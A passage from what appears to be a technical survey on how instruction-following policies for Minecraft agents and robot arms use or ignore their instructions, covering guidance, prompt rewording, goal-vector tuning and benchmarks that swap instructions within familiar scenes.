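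When R is close to 1, the KL penalty is close to zero and the vector has almost no influence, a condition called posterior collapse. The policy then behaves as it would without an instruction, whichever clip the user shows it.

Invented numbers show why the loss cannot choose between these encoders:

| What the vector records | BC | KL | Total loss | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost every movement | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0.1 |
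| The task | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Almost nothing | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.9 |

In the ideal case, adding information to the vector reduces the cloning loss by as much as it increases the KL penalty, so the total stays the same. With a different weight on the penalty, the two changes would no longer cancel. A low weight, such as GROOT's 0.01, makes the penalty rise by less than the loss falls, which favours detailed copying.

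But the weight controls only how much information the vector holds. The same amount could describe a player's movements or the object they were after. Neither part of the loss depends on which one the user cares about.

### What captions add

GROOT-2 gets this missing information from captions on some of the recordings. For the rest, training works much as it does for GROOT. For a captioned recording, the system draws a vector z from the distribution that it assigns to the caption, and training minimises

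−Σ log π(action | frames so far, z) − 0.1 × log e(z | clip),

where e(z | clip) is the probability that the video encoder gives to that vector. The first part trains the policy to act on captions. The second trains the encoder to give a clip a vector that would also suit its description. A caption such as "put the red moon to the blue moon" mentions colours and shapes but not the path of the robot's arm, so the encoder learns to give the path less weight.

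The quoted caption comes from Language Table, a simulated environment in which a robot arm pushes eight coloured blocks around a board. Cai and colleagues tested how well their agents could follow video instructions there:

| Agent | Success with video instructions |
|---|---|
| GROOT, no captions | 8% |
| GROOT-2, half of the recordings captioned | 76% |
| GROOT-2 without the labelling loss | 10% |
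| GROOT-2, all recordings captioned | 78% |

Captions on half of the recordings were therefore almost as good as captions on all of them. The paper is inconsistent about the version without the labelling loss, since its text reports no completed tasks for it. In either case, videos of that version's attempts show the arm copying the path from the clip regardless of the blocks' colours and shapes.

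Captions also helped in Minecraft, where about 35% of the recordings had them. Success at hunting with video goals rose from 28% for GROOT to 48% for GROOT-2. GROOT tended to repeat the attack action, while GROOT-2 followed the animals. Success at planting, which GROOT already did well, barely changed.

Some ambiguity remained. In Language Table, GROOT-2's success rate was about six percentage points lower with video than with text. Cai and colleagues suggest that some clips fit two kinds of task. For example, if an arm pushes a red block right until it touches a blue one, the instruction could have been to bring the blocks together or to move the red one right. With the blocks in new positions, these instructions require different movements. Captions from other recordings can teach the encoder which description is more common, but both accurately describe this clip.

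The six-point gap is no larger than the margins of error, so it is weak evidence for this explanation. But the researchers chose clips "with relatively clear intentions", five for each kind of task. Clips that users record casually would probably be ambiguous more often.

The choice of labels also affects which parts of a clip the agent treats as instructions. In a test on 35 Atari games, Cai and colleagues labelled recordings with the player's score instead of a sentence. In most of the games, the trained agent scored low after a clip of weak play and high after a clip of strong play, so it treated the player's skill as part of the request. The test was meant to produce this behaviour, but a user who records a clumsy demonstration would rather have the agent do the task well.

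Replacing a clip with a caption can make a robot less likely to complete the task. In *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?*, Gu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of input on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, using clips of people doing the same tasks on a real table. With no distracting objects around, versions of the pretrained robot policy π0.5 that received frames from the clip succeeded about half the time on average. When π0.5 instead received a sentence that a vision-language model had written from the clip, it succeeded about 19% of the time on average.

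The sentence may have left out something important, but π0.5 may also have used the sentence badly. Another system also described the clip in words but passed them to a planner. It put a bowl on a plate in 71% of attempts, compared with 47% for the better of the two π0.5 versions that received the clip. The benchmark also trains and tests policies on the same ten tasks, so a policy mainly has to recognise which task a clip shows. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether it can tell intended details from incidental ones.

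### Pointing at the target

A user can reduce incidental details by marking what matters. Cai, Mu and colleagues (2025), in *ROCKET-2*, argue that goal images often "over-specify details", which makes policies sensitive to lighting or background textures. Their Minecraft agent receives a picture with a mask over the target and a separate input for the type of interaction, such as breaking, using or approaching. The picture can show the scene from the user's own view, so the user can mark a sheep that the agent can't yet see.

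The training data again comes from hindsight relabelling. The researchers find each moment when a recorded player interacted with an object, and a segmentation model traces that object back through the earlier frames. Any frame that shows the object can then serve as the goal picture. The goal is now one object and an interaction type, not everything visible at the end of the recording.

Marking the target did not ensure that the policy could find it. Trained with behavioural cloning alone, ROCKET-2 succeeded in 65% of attempts on three tasks. Success rose to 94% when training also required it to predict whether the target was in view and where its centre was.

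The player with an oak beside the door could specify which tree to cut by putting a mask on one of the birches. In one demonstration, ROCKET-2 went to the marked tree although a similar one was in the scene. The benchmark that Cai and colleagues used also tests this kind of choice. If the task is to kill the sheep in the right-hand pen, killing one in the left-hand pen counts as a failure. STEVE-1 with text goals and GROOT with video goals succeeded less than 20% of the time on most of the benchmark's tasks.

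The agent still has to choose how to reach the target. When the researchers marked a hay bale behind a house, ROCKET-2 went around the left side in some runs and the right side in others. They present this as a sign of flexibility, and most users would not mind unless one route crossed a field of crops. The interaction type specifies whether the agent should break the target or only approach it, but leaves other choices to the policy. In a task to place a door next to a diamond block, the benchmark accepts any side of the block, although a person furnishing a house would probably care which side.

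A mask also doesn't specify when to stop. A user who marks a tree may want one log or the whole trunk. ROCKET-2's training segments end with the interaction, so they don't show when the player had enough or what the player did next. The policy has no input for a second mask marking something to leave alone.

ROCKET-2 sometimes stopped one step short of its target, but this seems to be a lack of skill. Cai and colleagues attribute it to the agent misjudging distance when the user's view differs greatly from its own. Replacing the goal picture with the agent's current view reduced the problem.

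Even the target can be uncertain, because a marked oak could stand for that oak, any oak or any tree. ROCKET-2 learned from pictures that showed the exact object the player went on to use, but when the researchers gave it a picture of a house from a different Minecraft world, it looked for a similar house. Seo and Yoon always train their agent with pictures from other worlds, so for that agent a marked oak means any oak, and marking the one beside the door would not single it out.

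Seo and Yoon chose this training because a policy can still use the background as a shortcut when the picture and the recording come from the same world, even if a mask marks the target. They also criticise GROOT's clips for mixing the target with the demonstrator's behaviour and the layout of the scene. In tests where the target started out of view, their agent achieved clean success in 39% of mining episodes and 47.5% of hunting episodes, which was 1.7 and 2.4 times the rate of the strongest agent they compared it with. Some of this gap must come from skill at searching, which their method trains directly, so the figures don't show how much the clearer goals contributed.

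## Can the instruction be made to count for more?

A mask or a better clip gives the policy a clearer goal, but the policy may still default to behavior it learned in pretraining. Researchers can increase the goal's influence without retraining the policy. They can amplify the goal's effect on each action (a method called guidance), reword the instruction, or adjust the goal vector directly.

### Guidance

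Guidance is a technique from image generation. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) trained an image generator to make predictions both with a condition, such as the kind of object to show, and without one. By combining the two predictions, they could trade some of the variety in the images for quality.

Lifshitz and colleagues use the same method in STEVE-1. During fine-tuning, they left out the goal embedding 10% of the time, so the policy also learned to predict actions without a goal. When the agent plays, the policy makes both predictions at every timestep. Each prediction is a list of logits, which are log probabilities up to an added constant. The agent then chooses its action from

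guided logits = (1 + λ) × logits with the goal − λ × logits without the goal.

At λ = 0, this is the ordinary prediction with the goal. As λ rises, the agent's prediction moves further in whatever direction the goal shifted it.

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, and multiplying a logit by a number raises the probability to that power. The formula therefore amounts to

guided p(a) ∝ p(a | o, g)^(1+λ) / p(a | o)^λ.

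By Bayes' rule, p(a | o, g) is proportional to the behavioural prior times the goal's fit. Substituting this puts 1 + λ copies of the prior above the line and λ copies below it, which leaves one:

guided p(a) ∝ p(a | o) × p(g | a, o)^(1+λ).

The prior keeps its usual weight, while the fit counts 1 + λ times. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result for policies that learn from relabelled recordings.

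In the earlier example, 80% of players chop the oak (A) and 20% walk on to the birches (B). The table shows how often the agent would choose B at different strengths of guidance.

| How well the goal fits B compared with A | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as well | 33% | 50% | 94% |
| Equally well | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Slightly worse (1 to 1.1) | 19% | 17% | 12% |

If the user asked for birch and the vector retains some of that request, guidance can stop the prior from overriding it. But B stays at 20% however high λ is if the goal fits both options equally well, because guidance amplifies only what the goal contains.

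The last row shows a possible side effect. Suppose the user asks only for "wood", and the text-to-goal translator happens to produce a vector slightly closer to oak than to other kinds of wood. Guidance amplifies this bias just as it would if the user had asked for oak. The encoder and translator then determine more of what the instruction left open.

The same arithmetic applies to the pickaxe request that the captioned VPT ignored. Without guidance, the words had to favour the wooden pickaxe by 19 to 1 to cancel out the habit. At λ = 5, about 1.6 to 1 would be enough. These figures are only approximate because they treat a whole course of action as one choice, while STEVE-1 applies guidance separately at each timestep, which gives somewhat different totals.

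### What guidance did for STEVE-1

With λ tuned for each task, STEVE-1 collected 7.5 times as much dirt, 15 times as much wood and 23 times as many seeds as it did at λ = 0. It also travelled 1.7 times as far. The small gain in distance makes sense because VPT already runs around by default, so the goal didn't need to change its behaviour much.

The gain for wood is harder to explain this way, since VPT gathers wood by default too. Guidance may also have made the agent more persistent. If the agent has a 95% chance of continuing to hold the attack button on each frame, it will hold it for the 60 frames needed to break a log in about 5% of its attempts. At 99% per frame, it will do so in about 55%. A small increase in this probability could therefore multiply the number of logs by twelve, even if the agent was already trying to chop trees. Persistence matters less for dirt, which breaks much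 faster.

At λ = 0, a policy trained for guidance, sometimes without a goal, did only slightly worse on a few measures than one that always had a goal in training. At λ = 3, it collected two to three times as many items as the other policy, which cannot use guidance.

For dirt and logs, performance peaked at around λ = 5 to 7 and then fell, likely because of errors in the two predictions. Suppose the goal raises the probability of a sensible action from 50% to 90%, and that of a useless one from 0.01% to 0.1% because the network estimates such rare actions badly. At λ = 0, the sensible action is 900 times as likely as the useless one. At λ = 5, the useless action is about six times as likely as the sensible one, because the goal raised its probability tenfold and less than doubled the sensible action's. *SENTINEL* (2025) found a similar trade-off in a humanoid robot, where stronger guidance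 made movements match commands better but lowered the success rate.

The best λ also depends on what the researchers measure. Lifshitz and colleagues counted items, so their peak is the setting at which the agent collects the most wood. A user who wants only three logs might prefer a weaker setting.

Frans and colleagues tested guidance on 24 simulated tasks, such as steering through mazes and moving cubes, where the goal was a particular state to reach. They compared a setting equivalent to λ = 2 with the ordinary goal-conditioned policy. Average success rose on 17 tasks and fell on three, although many of the differences were small. In one of the largest gains, success at moving a single cube using camera images rose from 13% to 37%.

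### Longer prompts

Lifshitz and colleagues also improved STEVE-1's performance by lengthening its instructions with phrases related to the task. They borrowed the idea from users of image generators, who often list many descriptive terms. The table shows how much dirt the agent collected.

| Instruction | Blocks of dirt | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| "break a flower" | 0.7 | −0.2 to 1.6 |
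| "collect seeds" | 2.7 | 0.9 to 4.5 |
| "dig as far as possible" | 3.9 | 2.8 to 5.0 |
| "get dirt" | 9.2 | 5.7 to 12.7 |
| "get dirt, dig hole, dig dirt" plus "gather a ton of dirt, collect dirt" | 26.7 | 19.9 to 33.5 |

The longest instruction yielded 2.9 times as much dirt as "get dirt". Similar lists yielded 1.6 times as much wood and 3.3 times as many seeds.

Of the added phrases, "a ton of" adds an amount and "dig hole" adds a method. The others mostly repeat the request. The amount probably matters little, because CLIP-style encoders represent quantities poorly and a clip of under a second is too short to show a large amount of anything.

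Repetition may help by making the vector less ambiguous to the policy. "Get dirt" could match clips of a player digging, picking up a loose block or looking through an inventory, while clips that match all five phrases are more likely to show digging. The vector then specifies the activity more clearly, but not which dirt to take or which garden to leave alone.

More guidance would probably not have had the same effect, because the researchers' tests with text goals already used λ = 6, which is in the range where performance peaked. So the longer prompt seems to have improved the vector's direction, whether or not it also strengthened the vector. Repeating "get dirt" five times would help separate the effect of length from that of the synonyms.

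The list for seeds adds something more useful. Minecraft players get seeds by breaking grass. This is missing from "collect seeds", but the longer prompt begins with "break tall grass", which supplies a method that the translator or the policy would otherwise have to fill in. The longer prompt also includes "run around in circles", which someone who wants seeds has no reason to care about. A prompt chosen because it raises a count can contain requirements that the user does not have.

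Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, searched systematically for effective ways to word instructions for π0.5, a pretrained robot policy that they left unchanged. One model described what the robot should be doing at each stage of a task, and a language model rewrote the descriptions in 16 ways, varying the verbs, object names and phrasing but keeping the meaning. The researchers tried each version on the robot, kept the most successful, and trained a model to produce similar instructions as the robot worked. In the scenes used for training, this improved performance by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on a real robot.

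The descriptions of each stage add information about how to do the task. Rewording an instruction should not add any, but Jeong and colleagues found that instructions with similar meanings could lead to very different behaviour. Before the search, the stage descriptions made the robot more successful in the training scenes but less successful in altered ones. The finished system therefore keeps the user's original instruction unless it predicts that a new one will help. No wording can produce a skill the policy never learned, such as pouring from a cup if it has only learned to pick things up and put them down.

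### Tuning the goal vector

Instead of searching for better words, Zhao, Lian and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Latent Goal by Learning from Trajectory Preference*, adjust the vector itself. Their method, Preference Goal Tuning, leaves the policy unchanged and works as follows:

1. Encode a starting instruction, either text or a clip, as a vector g₀.
2. Let the agent play several hundred episodes with this vector.
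3. Rank the episodes by the game's reward or a person's judgement, and keep the best 150 and the worst 150.
4. Pair good episodes with bad ones at random, and adjust the vector to make the good episodes more likely and the bad ones less likely.
5. If useful, repeat the process from the new vector.

For an episode, let

Δ = Σ log [ π(action | observation, g) / π(action | observation, g₀) ],

where the sum runs over the recorded actions. Δ is positive if the new vector g makes those actions more likely than g₀ did. For each pair, training minimises

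−log σ( β × [Δ of the good episode − Δ of the bad episode] ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. This loss comes from direct preference optimization, a method for training language models on ranked answers. Before any tuning, both Δs are zero and the loss is 0.69. With β = 0.6, the value that Zhao and colleagues used, the loss falls to 0.26 if Δ reaches 1 for the good episode and −1 for the bad one.

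Tuning the vector only to imitate good episodes, without bad ones for comparison, lowered performance on three of four tasks. Success at mining obsidian dropped from 42% to 18%, whereas tuning on pairs of good and bad episodes raised it to 57%. This is probably because good and bad episodes share many habits. Imitating the good ones reinforces those habits too, while comparing the two largely cancels them out. Guidance does something similar when it subtracts the prediction made without a goal.

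Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 17 Minecraft tasks. It improved performance by an average of 72.0% for GROOT, the agent that follows longer clips, and 81.6% for STEVE-1. A few tasks with very low starting scores raise these averages considerably. For example, GROOT's success rate at using flint and steel rose from 1.2% to 7.4%, a gain of 517%. The median gains were 34% for GROOT and 30% for STEVE-1.

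STEVE-1's average also leaves out two tasks it never succeeded at, before or after tuning. Its hunting score fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. Its score for collecting wood rose by only 4.6%, perhaps because it was already good at this.

The researchers tested whether the gains carried over by changing the world, the landscape, the agent's tools or the position of objects. In these new settings, the gains averaged 73.8% for GROOT and 36.9% for STEVE-1.

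Another experiment compared tuning GROOT's goal vector, which has 512 numbers, with tuning all 86 million numbers in the policy. On six tasks in familiar settings, neither method was consistently better. For making a stonecutter, tuning the whole policy raised the success rate from 31% to 62%, while tuning the vector raised it to 45%. In changed settings, tuning the vector worked better on all six tasks, by 13.4% on average. There, tuning the whole policy raised the stonecutter success rate only from 20.0% to 21.2%, while tuning the vector raised it to 23.4%.

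Zhao and colleagues think that the full policy memorised details of the places where it trained. A vector of 512 numbers has less room for such details. But three methods that adjusted more numbers, between 15,000 and 393,000, did better than the tuned vector at hunting in changed settings, reaching 25% to 27% compared with 22%.

### When the best vector is not a sensible prompt

Zhao and colleagues started with five different prompts for collecting wood. After repeated rounds of tuning, all five vectors did better than the best clip people had selected as a prompt.

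The encoder may have lost part of what the prompt meant, and tuning may have restored it. Tuning may also have found a vector that happens to suit the policy's quirks, regardless of what that vector would mean to a person. Or the ranking may have added a preference that the prompt did not contain. For most of these tasks, the game's reward determined which episodes were best. For wood, the researchers' score rises with quantity, so tuning pushes the vector towards "get as much wood as possible". That raises the benchmark score, but a user who asked for "some wood" did not ask for as much as possible.

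A policy's quirks can affect how it responds to an instruction. In *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, Li (2025) averaged the robot policy π0's internal responses to an instruction over 20 demonstrations of each task, then converted the averages back into words. The resulting text was unintelligible to people, but the robot still completed the tasks about 70% of the time when given it as an instruction.

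Li also found that the robot could fail to follow a clear instruction even when it had the necessary skills. It could put cream cheese in a bowl and put a bowl on a cabinet, but not put the cream cheese on the cabinet. On 20 new combinations like this, it succeeded 9% of the time. Success rose to 83% when Li blended the internal responses for two familiar tasks, moving gradually from the first to the second during the attempt. The blend added information, because someone had to choose the two tasks and the timing. But it required no new training, so the original failures were not simply due to a lack of skill.

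In Minecraft too, an agent that fails after a sensible prompt may have the skill but not receive a vector that brings it out. GROOT could not complete a task with a trident when given ordinary clips, but it succeeded a few times after Zhao and colleagues tuned its vector to imitate 20 human recordings.

Tuned vectors are harder to check than sentences. A user can read "get wood from the birches" and see that it leaves out the oak by the door, but to find a similar gap in a vector of 512 numbers, the user would have to watch what the agent does in many situations.

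Ranking episodes could also give the agent information that the original instruction left out. A player who wants to keep the oak could rank every episode in which it survives above every episode in which the agent cuts it down. This would work only if some vector makes the policy spare the tree. The ranking could also produce a vector that means "prefer birches", which would satisfy the ranking if the other trees nearby were birches. That vector would then fail in a forest where the player wanted oak wood.

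There is little evidence yet on how well the method learns such personal preferences. In one test, people ranked GROOT's attempts to climb a hill, and training used 40 good and 40 bad episodes. The agent's rating rose from 24.8 to 26.0, with an uncertainty of about 0.9 on each figure. Judging 80 episodes is a lot of work for someone who wants the agent to collect wood only once.

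## Do robots follow the instruction or the scene?

Robots let us test the same account on a different kind of policy. A vision-language-action model is a robot policy built on a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text. Developers add a way to output movements and train the result on demonstrations, each pairing camera images and an instruction with a robot's actions. In π0.5, the vision-language part processes the images and words, and a separate action module uses the result to generate a short series of arm movements at a time.

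π0.5's action module has access to a representation of every word in the instruction, whereas STEVE-1 compresses the instruction into a single vector. So when a robot running π0.5 does the wrong thing, information lost in compression is a less likely cause.

Most of the studies below use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm does tasks such as putting a bowl in a drawer. It has four suites of ten tasks, with 50 demonstrations per task. Developers usually train and test on the same tasks, and recent policies succeed more than 90% of the time.

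### Removing the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trained one policy on images alone and compared it with a policy that also received instructions. On 24 simulated tabletop tasks, the policy without instructions succeeded 44.6% of the time and the one with them 47.8%. On LIBERO, the difference depended on the suite:

| LIBERO suite | Trained without instructions | Trained with instructions |
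|---|---|---|
| Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

In the Object, Spatial and Long suites, each scene comes with one task, whereas all ten Goal tasks share a scene.

This experiment measures how much a benchmark requires the instruction, not whether a policy that was given instructions learned to use them. *When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests the latter by removing the instruction from finished policies. Without instructions, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded on 69.1% of LIBERO attempts, π0.5 on 51.7% and π0 on 18.5%, compared with 94% to 97% for the three policies with instructions.

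A high score without instructions shows that the scene was enough. A low score is harder to interpret, because an empty instruction is unfamiliar to the policy. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) found that SmolVLA, a small policy, failed all 500 attempts at the Object suite without an instruction, while OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96% of attempts. Either SmolVLA relied heavily on the words, or it failed because the empty instruction was unfamiliar. The figures also vary between studies. Without instructions, π0.5 succeeded on the Object suite 57% of the time in Fang and colleagues' test and 32% in Grant and colleagues'.

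### Why training has little reason to use the words

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive a limit on how much an instruction can help during training. Write v for the camera images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. The lowest cloning loss that a policy can reach is the entropy of the action, meaning the uncertainty that remains about it. This is H(a | v, ℓ) for a policy that receives the instruction and H(a | v) for one that does not. The difference between them is the mutual information between action and instruction, which can be written in two ways:

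I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a).

The last term, the uncertainty about the instruction once the action is known, cannot be negative. The mutual information is therefore at most H(ℓ | v), the uncertainty about the instruction for someone who sees only the scene. If the scene nearly determines the instruction, H(ℓ | v) is no larger than some small number ε, and

H(a | v, ℓ) ≤ H(a | v) ≤ H(a | v, ℓ) + ε.

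The penalty for a policy that ignores every instruction is then at most ε. Suppose 99% of the demonstrations showing a certain drawer come with the instruction "open the drawer" and the rest with "close the drawer". The penalty for ignoring the instruction is at most 0.08 bits. If ten instructions were equally common in that scene, the penalty could be up to 3.3 bits, about 41 times as much.

The bound limits how much a policy can gain from the words, but does not prove that the policy will ignore them. Xu and colleagues argue that an action module starting from random weights will tend towards the simpler solution of using images alone. The bound applies to the log-probability loss, whereas π0.5 minimises a squared error, so the bound describes π0.5 only approximately.

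The choice of model, as well as the training data, affects whether a robot follows the instruction or the scene. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several policies on the same two tasks, each filmed from its own camera angle. They then tested each instruction with the other task's camera angle. π0 and π0.5 did the task that matched the camera angle in at least 99% of attempts, while SmolVLA never did. Changing only SmolVLA's vision-language model made it start following the camera angle. Although the original SmolVLA avoided this shortcut, it completed the instructed task only 10% of the time.

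If the scene and the instruction each identify the task, at least three kinds of policy fit the demonstrations. One recognises the scene and does what people did there. Another recognises the instruction and repeats the movement that went with it. A third finds the object the instruction names. These policies behave alike until someone pairs a scene with an instruction that never appeared with it in training. The rule of habit times fit is undefined for such pairings.

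### False instructions in familiar scenes

Fang and colleagues built a benchmark of such pairings, called LIBERO-CF. They kept the scenes the policies had trained on but requested a different task that was possible there. π0.5 completed the requested task in 13.2% of attempts and the task it had trained on in that scene in 60.9%. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. This is override, much like VPT making a stone pickaxe when asked for a wooden one.

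Some of the failures must reflect a lack of skill, since picking up a new object may require a new grip. To control for this, the researchers removed the object from the old task and repeated one set of instructions. Average success across the three policies doubled from 20% to 40%, and the gripper touched the right object in 64% of attempts, up from 39%. The instructions required the same movements as before, so the policies already had the skill to do some of the tasks they had failed.

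A robot's response to a false instruction can also have more than one explanation. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 "do not" followed by the usual task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. A policy that ignored words would do this, and so would one that recognised the name of the task but missed the "not".

Across five vision-language-action models and more than 420,000 simulated attempts, Grant and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify the kind of prompt a model had received from its internal state, with over 99% accuracy. The kinds included correct, empty and negated instructions, so the result doesn't show that the models represent the full meaning of a sentence. The prompt's effect on behaviour depended on the scene. Without an instruction, a policy called X-VLA succeeded 60% of the time on the Object suite and 10% on Goal. The researchers conclude that the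 models encode the prompt but use it mainly when the scene does not identify the task.

Two other studies support this. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) covers 21,350 episodes, in which OpenVLA-OFT followed a swapped instruction when the words were the only cue but did not follow it when the layout predicted the task. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that changing the instruction altered a policy's intermediate action predictions, but the words contributed only weakly to the final action.

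### Several instructions in one scene

When a scene allows several tasks, researchers can change the instruction and keep everything else the same. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) does this with a red object and a blue object, one above the other. The policies had learned all the movements the test required, but the test combined colours and positions in new ways. Picking at random would succeed 50% of the time.

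| Policy | "Top" | "Bottom" | "Red" | "Blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Being-H0.5 | 100% | 30% | 95% | 45% |
| π0.5 | 65% | 50% | 70% | 35% |

Being-H0.5 favoured the upper object whatever the instruction, a habit tied to the scene. GR00T-N1.6 was reacting to the words, because it got both colours wrong 95% of the time. A policy that ignored the words could not do that, since any choice that was wrong under one instruction would have been right under the other. According to the researchers, "red" had been paired with a downward movement in training, so the word triggered that movement even when the red object was on top.

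The test only works if the combinations are new. If "red" had still meant "down", GR00T-N1.6 would have looked as though it understood colours.

### Words that trigger a memorised movement

Other evidence suggests that robots don't simply ignore language. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) changed LIBERO tasks in ways that mostly required a new movement, and recorded 381 attempts by π0.5. The model followed a familiar behaviour in 69% of them, followed the changed task at least approximately in 27%, and moved without any clear pattern in 4%. Sometimes it did a task other than the scene's original one, so the new words had evidently affected its choice. For example, when told to put a plate on a cabinet, it might put a bowl there, as in one of its demonstrations.

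The policy tracked objects by sight rather than replaying fixed movements. When the researchers shifted the target by 10 centimetres, the arm adjusted. In nine attempts they both swapped two objects and shifted them, and each time the arm followed the wrong object, the one now near the target's old position.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, devised a way to tell the scene's influence from the instruction's. Moving the requested object is not enough, because an arm that returns to the object's old place could be responding to either. They therefore left the scene alone and asked for another object in it, one that had stood somewhere else when the policy learned to pick it up. This gives three possible destinations:

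- **The old task's target:** the scene determines the movement.
- **The place where the requested object stood in training:** the words have triggered a memory.
- **The requested object itself:** the policy has found it in the image.

OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA went to the old task's target. π0 and a variant of it went to the place they associated with the requested object, as did π0.5 in most attempts. Different policies therefore tend to take different shortcuts. A movement memorised along with a sentence is not part of the behavioural prior as defined here, because it needs an instruction to trigger it.

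In π0.5, the instruction reaches the action module by two routes that can conflict. One is direct, and the other goes through the image, where the object's name helps to pick out the matching region. Zhang and colleagues moved the target and blocked one route at a time. With both routes open, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 attempts. Blocking the image route reduced this to zero, while blocking the direct route raised it to 64. In the original scenes, the arm still reached the target in 199 of 200 attempts with the direct route blocked, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the conflict.

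Grant and colleagues report a stronger form of memorised movement. They recorded the internal activity of π0.5's action module during one task and inserted it during another. In a test with a real robot arm, they then moved the recorded task's object by 10 to 15 centimetres. The arm went to the old coordinates in all 50 attempts, but it went to the moved object without the inserted activity. The experiment shows that the recorded activity contains a path to a fixed place, but gives less evidence about how the policy behaves when it can use its current view.

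### Comparing the repairs

Researchers have tried to make policies use the instruction by changing how the policies are trained or how they choose actions. The table gives one result for each method, but the results cannot be ranked because the tests and starting policies differ.

| Repair | Test | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangForce | Real robot, four kinds of vegetable | 59% | 81% |
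| APT | Simulated pick-and-place, new objects | 56% | 84% |
| Task scrubbing, on π0 | Instructions paired with the other task's camera angle | 0% | 48% |
| Pathway-specific guidance, on π0.5 | LIBERO objects swapped | 17% | 41% |

LangForce makes predictions with and without the instruction during training. In addition to imitating the demonstrations, it rewards

log [ π(a | v, ℓ) / p(a | v) ] = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

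The right-hand side measures how much seeing the action helps in guessing the instruction. An action that would be taken in that scene under any instruction scores zero. The method raised success from 55.2% to 66.5% on a set of simulated tasks unlike the training scenes, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on the 24 tabletop tasks. The vegetables are a better test of language because Lian and colleagues recorded the demonstrations for all four vegetables in the same scene.

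APT first trains the action module on images and actions alone, so that it learns which actions are typical in each scene. APT then adds the instructions. By that stage the module has already learned what it can from the images, so it can reduce the loss further only by using the instruction. The two versions compared in the table had the same design, but only one went through the first stage.

APT's bound still applies to both methods. If the probabilities are accurate, neither LangForce's average extra reward nor APT's improvement from adding words can exceed H(ℓ | v). Both methods can make better use of the few demonstrations in which the words matter, but they cannot supply variety that the data lack. Lian and colleagues themselves call collecting more ambiguous scenes the fundamental solution.

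Relying more on words may also make a policy worse at handling moved objects. Xu and colleagues tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that either swaps the positions of objects or changes which object is requested. LangForce did better than π0.5 when the request changed but worse when the objects moved. They suggest that LangForce made too little use of visual information about where things were, although the two policies also differ in other ways. Across both kinds of change, the average scores were 11% for π0.5, 14% for LangForce, and 19% or 27% for APT, depending on whether its vision-language part was also trained.

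These averages are tentative because results differ between studies. Xu and colleagues measured success of at most 1% for π0.5 when the request changed, while Zhang and colleagues measured 29.6% on three of the same four suites. Chen and colleagues had to correct how the benchmark delivers instructions before running it, so the test software may explain part of the difference.

Gerigk and colleagues' method, task scrubbing, targets the policy's visual features. A small classifier is trained to predict the task from these features, while training also adjusts the features to make the classifier fail. Because the features keep changing, the instruction becomes the more dependable guide to the task. π0 stopped following the camera angle altogether, and its success on the original pairings barely changed. The method worked less well on π0.5. One of its three training runs kept the shortcut, and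 average success on the original pairings fell from 66% to 45%. The method needs a label for each task, and the researchers tested it only with two tasks at a time.

Zhang and colleagues' guidance requires no training. Ordinary guidance amplifies the whole difference that an instruction makes, which for π0.5 includes the pull towards the old place. They instead measure the effect of each route by blocking it, and use

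v_guided = v + 5 × (effect through the image) − 1 × (direct effect),

where v here is the movement that the policy is generating. With LIBERO's objects swapped, the arm first closed on the right one in 52.6% of attempts, up from 22.0%. Performance on the original tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%. Guidance on the whole instruction lowered it to 87.7%, and cut successful reaches for a moved can of alphabet soup from 21 to 5 out of 50. In most of those attempts the gripper closed on the butter that now stood in the can's old place.

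Whole-instruction guidance can also help. On LIBERO-CF, where the request changes but the objects mostly stay in place, Fang and colleagues found that π0.5 touched the requested object 40.5% of the time with this guidance, up from 30.8% without it. The rate rose to 46.3% when the guidance used a separately trained image-only policy as the comparison.

Chen and colleagues changed the data instead, adding mirrored or shifted scenes in which the same sentence requires a different movement. A policy therefore cannot succeed by memorising one movement per sentence. Success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On a real arm, success at new positions rose from 3 to 35 out of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. A robot may need both this data and scenes with several possible instructions, which keep it from memorising one movement per scene.

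### What if the instruction is vague?

All these methods were tested on requests with a definite right answer. They help when a policy ignores something the user stated, but there is little reason to expect them to fill in what the user left out.

Suppose three blocks are on a table, and people in the demonstrations picked up the left one 70% of the time, the middle one 20% and the right one 10%. "Pick up a block" fits all three equally well, so LangForce's extra reward is zero for each and the ideal policy keeps the same proportions. Guidance also leaves them unchanged, unless the model has learned to associate the word "block" with the left-hand side. In that case, guidance on the whole instruction could strengthen the default toward the left block.

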